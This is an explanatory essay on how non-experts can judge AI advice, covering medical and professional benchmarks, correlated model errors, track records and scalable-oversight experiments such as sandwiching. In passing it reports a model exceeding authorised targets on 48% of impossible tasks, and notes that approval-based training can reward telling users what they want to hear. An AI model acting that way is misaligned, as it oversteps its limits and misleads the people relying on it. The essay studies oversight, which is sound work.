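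In one case, two models had the same facts and reached opposite conclusions. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted violently to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose was due in two weeks and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, consulting an allergist and trying the drug again only where intensive care was available. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and protective medication, given her wishes and the lack of alternatives. It also recommended warning her that the next reaction could be worse, so its answer took the danger into account but weighed it differently. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

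More caution doesn't solve the problem, because in the first version, models and teams of models that avoided questionable recommendations also tended to leave out necessary ones. Safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint. Combining both kinds of error in one score requires deciding how many mild harms equal a severe one, and the revision uses 24. The researchers had a good statistical reason for choosing that ratio, since nearby ratios produced almost the same ranking of models, but they didn't choose it on medical grounds.

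The absolute rates probably make the advice look worse than it was. The grading program often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The program agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.80 and 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

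### Professional work and the wrong question

GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, covers a wider range of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each calling for a finished piece of work. Graders from the same professions then compared a model's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. According to Margondai and colleagues, the best 2025 model matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks, about three times the rate of the 2024 models.

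That figure is now old, and the newest models are hard to compare with it. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Artificial Analysis gives current models the same tasks in a test called GDPval-AA v2, but it ranks the models using blind comparisons between pairs of outputs. The ranking shows which model is ahead but not how often it beats a professional.

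The graders also agreed with each other only to a limited extent. Suppose each grader picks the truly better piece of work 80% of the time, with no ties. Two graders would then agree on 68% of comparisons. A model whose work was better 90% of the time would win only 74% of comparisons, and one whose work was always better would win 80%. Disagreement pulls scores towards 50%, so it matters little for a result just under half but would hide much of the lead of a model that was far better than the professionals.

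*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a less formal test, in which Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards". Both claims could be true, because a task with clear written instructions is easier than the same task in an office where many of the instructions are unwritten.

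Whoever writes such instructions has already decided what the problem is. This is why benchmarks are a poor test of whether a model notices a wrong question. Their makers try to remove such questions first. Jackson and colleagues had their program discard or rewrite ambiguous questions, including one about a copper mine's output. The specialists on the NOHARM study added missing details to some cases before any model received them. When a faulty question remains, a model can lose marks for good judgement. A model that objected to the Humanity's Last Exam question about the rarest noble gas, instead of answering "oganesson", would have been marked wrong.

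Research tests judgment more directly, since choosing the question is much of the job. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated models for the nonprofit METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

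### Is judgement falling behind?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, works best when a program can instantly tell whether an attempt succeeded. This is easy for code and much of mathematics, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and people may still disagree about it.

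Their own evidence comes from trials in which AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This supports the claim that there is a gap, but one round of trials can't show that it is growing.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI progress on benchmarks with progress in real work. METR's chart measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, counted in the time a person would need. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of this length are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own research and 41 times Google's figure. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. However, the benchmark estimates are partly extrapolated from other test scores, and real work is harder for reasons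 besides judgement, such as missing files and awkward software.

The opposing view is that judgement improves along with general capability. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse models being worse at a task with models not improving at it. One of Todd's examples is a benchmark that compares the scores models and experts give to more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models have improved steadily for three years and would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

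Todd also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, since a slower or noisier check still gives a training signal, and that skills learned on easy-to-check tasks carry over to others. OpenAI reports a result that fits this optimism. When its engineers gave models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is progress in balancing task completion against authorised limits. But OpenAI built the test after an incident of this kind, so the improvement may come more from targeted training than from greater knowledge.

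Some of Todd's other examples are weaker. A benchmark of "research taste" scores models on how little computing power their experiments need to reach a given result. It may still test taste, but it isn't an example of progress without easy verification, because a program can measure the score. Sales of AI-written books are a poor guide to the AI's judgement because they show only what people will buy.

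The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because models can get better at open-ended tasks while still falling further behind their own scores on verifiable ones. If models went from 40% to 90% on verifiable tasks and from 5% to 25% on open-ended ones, the gap would grow from 35 points to 65. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The two sides mainly disagree about how long the lag will last. Todd expects a couple of years, while Kapoor and colleagues expect open-ended work to delay AI research for longer. Settling this would require testing the same models on both kinds of task at several dates. For now, the evidence for a gap is strong, the evidence that it is growing is weaker, and the claim that judgement has stopped improving looks wrong.

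### When the answer key has worse judgement

Most of these tests treat experts' judgement as the ground truth, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer if the experts are wrong, as with the faulty answer keys in exams. This limitation will matter more as models improve.

Suppose experts' ratings are correct on 90 of 100 difficult cases. Graded against those ratings, a model that is right about all 100 will score 90%, while one that imitates the experts, mistakes included, will score 100%. On the benchmark of philosophical arguments, a model that noticed a flaw the experts had overlooked would give scores further from theirs and look worse. Training a model with the same scoring would reward it for copying the experts' mistakes.

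When experts disagree, we at least know that the answer key may be unreliable. Wu and colleagues used this by requiring three matching ratings before calling an error severe. But unanimous experts can share a mistake, and most of their raters worked at academic hospitals, where doctors may have similar habits. If a model recommends a treatment that all three raters reject, the recommendation may be dangerously wrong, or it may be better than what they would have chosen.

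Researchers could show the raters the model's reasons and let them reconsider. The mathematicians who wrote questions for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* corrected some of their official answers this way. This works well when the reasons are easy to check, as they often are in mathematics. On a medical case, a fluent model might persuade the raters to abandon a correct answer. Tracking what happens to the patients would be a better test, but it would be slow, and one patient's recovery would be weak evidence. The NOHARM study measured what doctors thought of the advice and did not follow any patients.

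## How can anyone judge an adviser who knows more than they do?

People relied on advisers who knew more than they did long before computers existed. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he wouldn't live long enough to do it for all his beliefs.

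Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word. A patient who knows no cardiology may have good reasons to believe that the cardiologist has good reasons for the diagnosis. The patient's reasons are about the cardiologist and add no medical evidence for the diagnosis, so a chain of people trusting one another has to end with someone who has that evidence. Asking other doctors about the cardiologist only makes the chain longer. Hardwig concludes that someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

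Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events involving charmed particles. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper, but somebody on the team did. When an AI system reaches a conclusion that no person has worked through, people can trace it back only to the system, and they don't know whether the system has good reasons for it.

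In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could do more than guess when choosing between two experts who disagree. He considers five sources of evidence: the arguments the two experts offer, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two (including credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Someone consulting an AI system often has only one adviser, but the same evidence bears on whether to accept its answer.

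### Advice you can't judge even afterwards

Economists study a similar problem in markets. A buyer can inspect clothes in the shop and learn whether a wine is good by drinking it, but a driver whose mechanic replaced the gearbox may never find out whether the old one would have lasted. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for purchases like the gearbox, whose quality the buyer often can't judge even after using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that buyers still worry after paying that they bought something they didn't need.

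Competition doesn't necessarily stop sellers from defrauding customers who can't assess the service they need. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model a competitive market with such customers and prove that it has no equilibrium without fraud. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested several remedies on 936 people in laboratory markets. Theory predicted that the market would be efficient if sellers were liable for providing a treatment that works, or if customers could see which treatment they received. In the experiment, liability helped much more than visibility, which helped only a little. Letting sellers build a reputation also had little effect, and competition lowered prices but didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable.

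AI answers fall into all of these categories. The factors of RSA-896 are like clothes, because anyone can check them before relying on them. A recipe is like wine, because people have to try it to judge it. A diagnosis of Still's disease is closer to the gearbox, since the patient may improve on steroids whether or not the diagnosis was right. The customer lacks the same information whether a wrong answer comes from fraud or from a machine's unintended mistake. Liability also helps less here than in the laboratory, because a patient can hold someone liable only for a failure that is discovered.

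### Arguments

Goldman distinguishes statements a novice can assess, such as when a fever comes, from those only an expert can assess, such as what a ferritin level implies. A novice can't assess most of the important steps in an expert's argument, or how strongly those steps support the conclusion.

A novice watching two experts argue can infer that one probably knows more if that expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a human judge rely partly on this inference. Goldman also considers whether quick, smooth replies are a sign of mastery, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give such replies without knowing the subject well.

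That sign is even weaker with AI systems. A cardiologist bluffing about rheumatology would probably hesitate or get the vocabulary wrong. A language model has learned from rheumatologists' writing and can write a confident paragraph whether its diagnosis is right or wrong. It can also produce a rebuttal to almost any objection in seconds, so answering every point is weaker evidence of expertise than it would be from a person.

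The reasons a model gives may not be what led it to the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical questions and found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time. But of all the medical concepts that either model cited in support, only 9% on average appeared in both explanations. This low overlap is what one would expect if the models often settled on an answer first and composed the reasons afterwards, but it doesn't prove that they did, because two good doctors might also cite different findings for the same diagnosis.

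Pushing back works better if the objection contains evidence. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which a model had given the same answer eight times out of eight. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 such answers. When researchers gave the model retrieved evidence against its answer, it abandoned 14–26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of its right ones, depending on the benchmark. A change of mind is therefore a useful warning that the original answer may be wrong, but the model still kept about three-quarters or more of its wrong answers.

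A user who knows nothing about the subject can also check a model by asking it about both a statement and its opposite. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a user can see this without knowing any arithmetic. The test misses the error if a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. As developers make models more consistent, the test will catch fewer errors, even if the models make just as many.

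### Agreement

One way to check an adviser is to ask a second one, but how much this helps depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They agree on 82%, and when they agree they are right 81/82 of the time, or about 98.8%. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every question and are still right only 90% of the time, so the second opinion adds no information.

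Most real cases lie in between. If both advisers have the same error rate p, and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong on a fraction p² + ρp(1 − p) of questions. When p is 10%, this gives the following results per 1,000 questions.

| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 10 | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 828 | 28 | 96.7% |
| 0.4 | 846 | 46 | 94.8% |
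| 1 | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |

If the two advisers' errors are independent, the second adviser disagrees with 90 of the first one's 100 mistakes, but with only 54 if their errors have a correlation of 0.4.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice knows the guru's opinion, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement counts only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle doesn't hold in general. For example, followers who are good at choosing a guru provide some evidence about the guru by following. But if a cardiologist and a rheumatologist both repeat the same AI system's answer about Still's disease, the patient has only one independent opinion.

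Asking a second AI system is a limited check on the first, because different systems often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

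In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a layperson cannot tell which one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were checked against the majority view of 100 people. If n judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) independent judges. With nine judges and a measured correlation of 0.39, that is 9 / 4.1, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this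 number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. This would make second opinions less useful as models improve, but faulty answer keys may explain part of the pattern. Two models that knew a subject perfectly would be marked wrong only where the official answer was wrong, and on those questions they would always give the same answer. *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), for example, first reported that all 67 models had got 17 of 330 mathematics questions wrong. A later audit traced all 17 to evaluation errors, such as an official answer written in a form that no reply could match. The random baseline is also too low, because some wrong options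 attract nearly everyone, including people.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, finds that agreement among models is much better evidence of a correct answer on some questions than on others. Four models from different developers each answered the same questions. On two sets of competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the four never all gave the same wrong answer, though there were only 60 problems. With a thousand possible answers, separate mistakes rarely match. All four gave the same wrong answer on 3% of GPQA Diamond questions and on 14% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The panel got only 37% of the GPQA questions right, which is oddly low for these models, so something may have gone wrong in running or marking that part. It still makes sense that agreement on an open-ended question with a precise answer is better evidence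 than agreement on a yes-or-no question.

Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Using classifiers that read each model's internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different companies lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Choosing models that behave differently seems to work a little better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels chosen this way gave 7.3 wrong majority answers per 100 GPQA Diamond questions, compared with 9.3 for equally capable panels.

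Asking one system the same question repeatedly is an unreliable way to check its answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Kaihua Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on most GPQA Diamond questions, and that 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Current models get far more of these questions right, but repetition still can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time.

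### Credentials and interests

A medical degree shows that people who know medicine have examined the doctor. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a benchmark score, but it is weaker evidence than a degree about abilities that weren't tested. The score also applies to only one version of the system, and an update can change a model's behaviour under the same brand name, whereas a doctor keeps most of their skills from one year to the next.

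Famous achievements used to be a good credential too. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, notes that outsiders who can't follow advanced mathematics can still recognise that someone has solved a famous problem. Solving one usually required new ideas, so it was evidence of deep understanding. An AI system that solved problems without producing such ideas would weaken that inference, though Goedecke isn't sure that current systems work this way. Even if proving a famous theorem is excellent evidence that a system can do mathematics, it gives a patient little reason to expect that the system will ask relevant medical questions, such as whether they have recently travelled abroad.

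Experts can appraise an AI system directly, but an appraiser who knows less than the system does will mark some right answers wrong. The same problem arises when the appraiser is another AI system. Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers as the key for grading other models. Each strong model underrated models stronger than itself and overrated weaker ones, because it shared some of the weaker models' mistakes.

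A human adviser's interests are easier to investigate than an AI system's. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice who can't follow the analysis can still look up who paid for it. Hardwig argues that bias matters more to laypeople than to experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves.

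An AI developer's commercial interests are well known, but it is hard to say how they would affect an answer about ferritin. The system may also have picked up tendencies that its developer never intended. For instance, training on human approval can reward telling people what they want to hear, and no disclosure form would list that. A user can check for this bias by asking the same question in two separate conversations, saying in one that they hope the answer is yes and in the other that they hope it is no. If the answer changes to match the stated hope, it deserves little trust.

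Comparing rival systems may not expose a bias they share. Goldman worries about biases that run through an entire discipline, since every expert the novice consults will have them too. AI companies could create the same problem by training their systems on the same kind of human approval. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody can tell which ones are, which is roughly the position of anyone choosing between AI systems today.

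### Track record

Goldman thinks that a track record may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check an answer that only experts can work out today. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An adviser who is repeatedly right about such things must know something about the subject, even if the novice never learns how the adviser reaches the answers.

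The strength of a track record depends on its length. Suppose a hospital checks 300 randomly chosen answers from an AI system and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If it had found one error, that limit would be about 1.6%. In general, n checks without an error give an upper limit of about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Showing that a system errs less than once in 10,000 answers would therefore take about 30,000 checks without an error.

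This assumes that the checker catches every error. A checker with a false acceptance rate of 40% catches only 60% of them, so 300 checks that find no errors give a limit of 3 / (0.6 × 300), or about 1.7%. A checker who knows less will accept more errors, and at a false acceptance rate of 80% the limit rises to 5%.

The limit also applies only to questions like the ones checked. Suppose that 80% of the hospital's questions are about drug doses, which a pharmacist can look up, and the other 20% are difficult diagnoses. If all 300 checks were of doses, the system could still be wrong on 30% of the diagnoses, and so on at least 6% of all questions. A random sample of 300 questions would include about 60 diagnoses, about 18 of them wrong, but the check would find those errors only if someone could recognize them. People tend to check what is easy to check, so track records are shorter for advice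 that is like the gearbox than for advice that is like clothes or wine.

When no adviser has a track record on a question, it helps to ask how the adviser could have learned to answer it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, with Kahneman studying its failures and Klein its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast distant political events generally don't, however confident they feel. Kahneman and Klein add that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and poor at others,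 without noticing the difference.

The same two conditions are a rough guide to judging AI systems. Models get prompt, clear feedback on code but little on whether a treatment plan was wise. A model may have read every published case of Still's disease, but journals select for interesting cases, and a published diagnosis may be wrong.

Fast feedback can be worse than none if it is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands between patients. His track record was excellent because he was spreading the disease.

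## Can people without the relevant expertise catch an AI's mistakes?

People who check an AI system's answers find only the errors they can recognise. To measure how often laypeople miss errors, researchers need questions that laypeople can't answer but someone else can.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind, known as sandwiching. The model is better at the task than the people supervising it but worse than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any method except consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the result.

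Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, illustrate the idea with medical advice. People with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or textbooks. The model's training data includes more medical research than any doctor has read, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The non-experts might, for example, accept only advice that the model gives consistently. Doctors then judge whether the approach worked.

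The non-experts stand in for people who will one day supervise systems that know more than any expert. Nobody will be able to score the results then, so the supervisors will need a method that works the first time, without feedback. If a method keeps succeeding where experts can score the results, that is some reason to trust it where they can't, although a more capable model may make different kinds of mistakes. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design, with non-experts who want software but can't reliably check it themselves. Experts then judge how closely the result matches what the non-experts wanted.

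### An early success

Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a simple experiment in which people chatted with an unreliable language model. One group answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with the model's help. Another group used the model to answer 100 questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Both groups also answered 100 other questions without the model.

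| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, choosing the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat its best score by about ten points on both tests, and beat their own unaided scores by 18 and 28 points. Some said they asked for definitions and single facts before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others said they asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the chat each time so that the model wouldn't repeat its earlier reply. They learned to trust it on historical facts and distrust its arithmetic.

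The experiment was small, with five people working on each test. The researchers excluded one person from each group, who had scored 84% and 89% without help. This was reasonable because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but it also made it harder to see cases where the model didn't help. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which wouldn't be available in real oversight. This seems to have mattered little, because their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

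The participants' confidence in their wrong answers is more worrying. On MMLU, using the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers, weighted by confidence, the group had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but was right on 81% of those. The researchers saw participants accept false claims because they sounded plausible, and concluded that the method wasn't good enough for high-stakes use.

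### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A person can do better than the model even if their reasoning about its answers never catches a mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the chats from the 2022 experiment. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. They were also right less often when they had restarted the chat, although they recommended restarting as one method. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY.

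Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The chats alone can't prove this, because people probably talk longer about harder questions. Longer chats would then end in wrong answers more often, even if each extra message helped a little. But the strategy is simple enough that we can calculate its effect.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and a model is right on 75%. If the model is equally reliable on the questions the person knows and on the others, the pair scores

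0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.825, or 82.5%.

The pair's score of 82.5% is 7.5 points higher than the model's, although the person never assessed anything the model wrote. If all the model's errors fall on questions the person can't answer, the model is wrong on 25 of those 70 questions in every hundred and right on 45, so the pair scores 30 + 45 = 75%, the same as the model alone. If all the errors fall on questions the person knows, the pair scores 100%. In all three cases the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, so the pair's score is better evidence of where the model's errors fall than of how well the person can check its work.

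The benefit also shrinks as the model improves.

| Model alone | Pair, if errors are independent | Pair, if the model errs only where the person is ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 96.5% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99% |

If the person's errors are independent of the model's, the person corrects 30% of the model's mistakes however good the model is, so the false acceptance rate is 70%. This is optimistic for a strong model, which will probably make few mistakes on things a layperson knows. As a larger share of its mistakes involves things the person doesn't know, the false acceptance rate approaches 100%.

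The same arithmetic nearly reproduces the 2022 MMLU result. People who scored 57.2% on four-option questions, and guessed whenever they didn't know, must have known about 43% of the answers. If they had deferred on the other 57% to a model that was right 57.2% of the time, they would have scored about 76%, and they actually scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since people and models tend to find the same questions easy and nobody knows exactly which of their beliefs are correct. But it shows that people could have reached that score without any skill at spotting bad answers.

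On QuALITY, the calculation gives 72%, and people scored 76.8%. There they could check what the model said against the story. Several asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. Even when the model only paraphrased, it often used a distinctive word, such as "Jupiter", that they could search for.

### Questions that almost nobody knows

To remove the advantage of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They gave a first guess, chatted with GPT-3.5 (an older OpenAI model) and answered again. When asked directly, the model got exactly three of each person's four questions right.

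The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. Accepting the model's direct answer every time would have made them right 75% of the time. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options, a simple form of debate. That half scored 73% and the other half 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

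The participants caught some errors. Of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, they answered 72 correctly. In 20 of these, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, about a fifth of the 192, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. But the overall score implies that they also gave wrong answers to about 100 questions the model had got right. With two options, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one, so rejecting answers raises the score only if more than half of the rejected answers are wrong.

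### Twenty minutes of research

People in the first experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. The main experiment gave participants more time and more evidence. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, and domain experts verified the answers. In one question, participants had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The translations differed in a single word.

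For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and moved the slider again. The researchers had warned them that GPT-4 was usually right but sometimes wrong, and 36 of its 48 answers (75%) were right. Finally, participants searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI chatbots, and moved the slider once more.

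Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For the funeral sentence, these included the exact meaning of each of the two words that differed. People who received the questions were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups would have scored slightly higher if they had accepted every answer without reading it. In total, the 106 people did about 1,700 hours of research, at 20 minutes per question.

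The group without the extra questions still rejected some of GPT-4's answers, and about half of those rejections were justified. Since only a quarter of the answers were wrong, the group was better than chance at choosing which ones to reject. But they averaged about 35.5 correct answers, slightly below the 36 they would have had by accepting all 48, because they lost slightly more by rejecting right answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

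More troubling, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less over the whole procedure when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so they had picked up some information about whether it was correct.

A single reader can reasonably become surer of a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong explanation contains five claims, one of them false, while every claim in a right explanation is true. A reader who checks two claims at random will miss the false one 60% of the time. A reader who started out 75% sure the answer was right and finds no mistake should become about 83% sure. In the other 40% of cases, the reader finds the false claim and rejects the answer. Averaged over wrong answers, confidence falls from 75% to 50%. People who correctly weigh what they find should become less confident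 in wrong answers on average, but these participants became more confident.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The participants' comments support this explanation. Many became surer of an answer because they had found nothing that specifically contradicted it. One, stuck on a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence when the searcher might not recognise one. For example, a layperson can confirm that an exception to the hearsay rule in GPT-4's answer exists without being able to tell whether it applies to the case.

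Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, and some of those errors may have come from misleading sources, which could also mislead a fair-minded searcher.

The first 67 participants earned $17.50 for each question they completed. The other 39 could earn another $15 for each right answer on 45 of the questions, but they too became more confident in wrong answers. In the first group, people who received GPT-4's research questions did worse than those who didn't (72% versus 74%). That gap disappeared in the second group, perhaps because of the bonus or because the instructions had changed.

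Ten more people did the same task with web search but never saw GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have pulled everyone towards the model's 75%, helping people who were weak at research and holding back those who were strong. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random. But their average shows that laypeople can make progress on such questions by searching, whereas the outsiders who tried GPQA barely beat guessing.

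Recchia and colleagues tested simple procedures on questions with two options, and they say their null results reveal little about how promising scalable oversight is in general. Their freelancers may have differed in how hard they tried. The help they received was also poor, since experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong. The study could reliably detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it may have missed a smaller one. The bias might also be weaker where answers are easier to evaluate. GPT-4 is now an old model too, although people would have even more reason to defer to a newer one that is right more often.

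### When the evidence is in the question

Laypeople do better when they can check an answer against material in front of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. These questions require careful reasoning but no legal knowledge, and each contains all the information needed to answer it. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw its explanations agreed with 89.2% of its right predictions but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. If those rates hold across all the questions, they scored about 73%, well above the AI alone.

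Explanations seem to help less when readers can't test them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that earlier studies found explanations made people more likely to follow AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. Showing the sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because it gave readers something to check. Showing the AI's confidence improved people's trust in it but not their decisions, because they still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones given with the same confidence.

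Many studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, but this doesn't show whether people can catch the AI's mistakes. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on difficult biology questions from about 5% to over 17%, but novices who copied every answer would also have improved. To test whether people catch mistakes, researchers have to compare people using the AI with the AI alone, or count how many of its wrong answers people accept.

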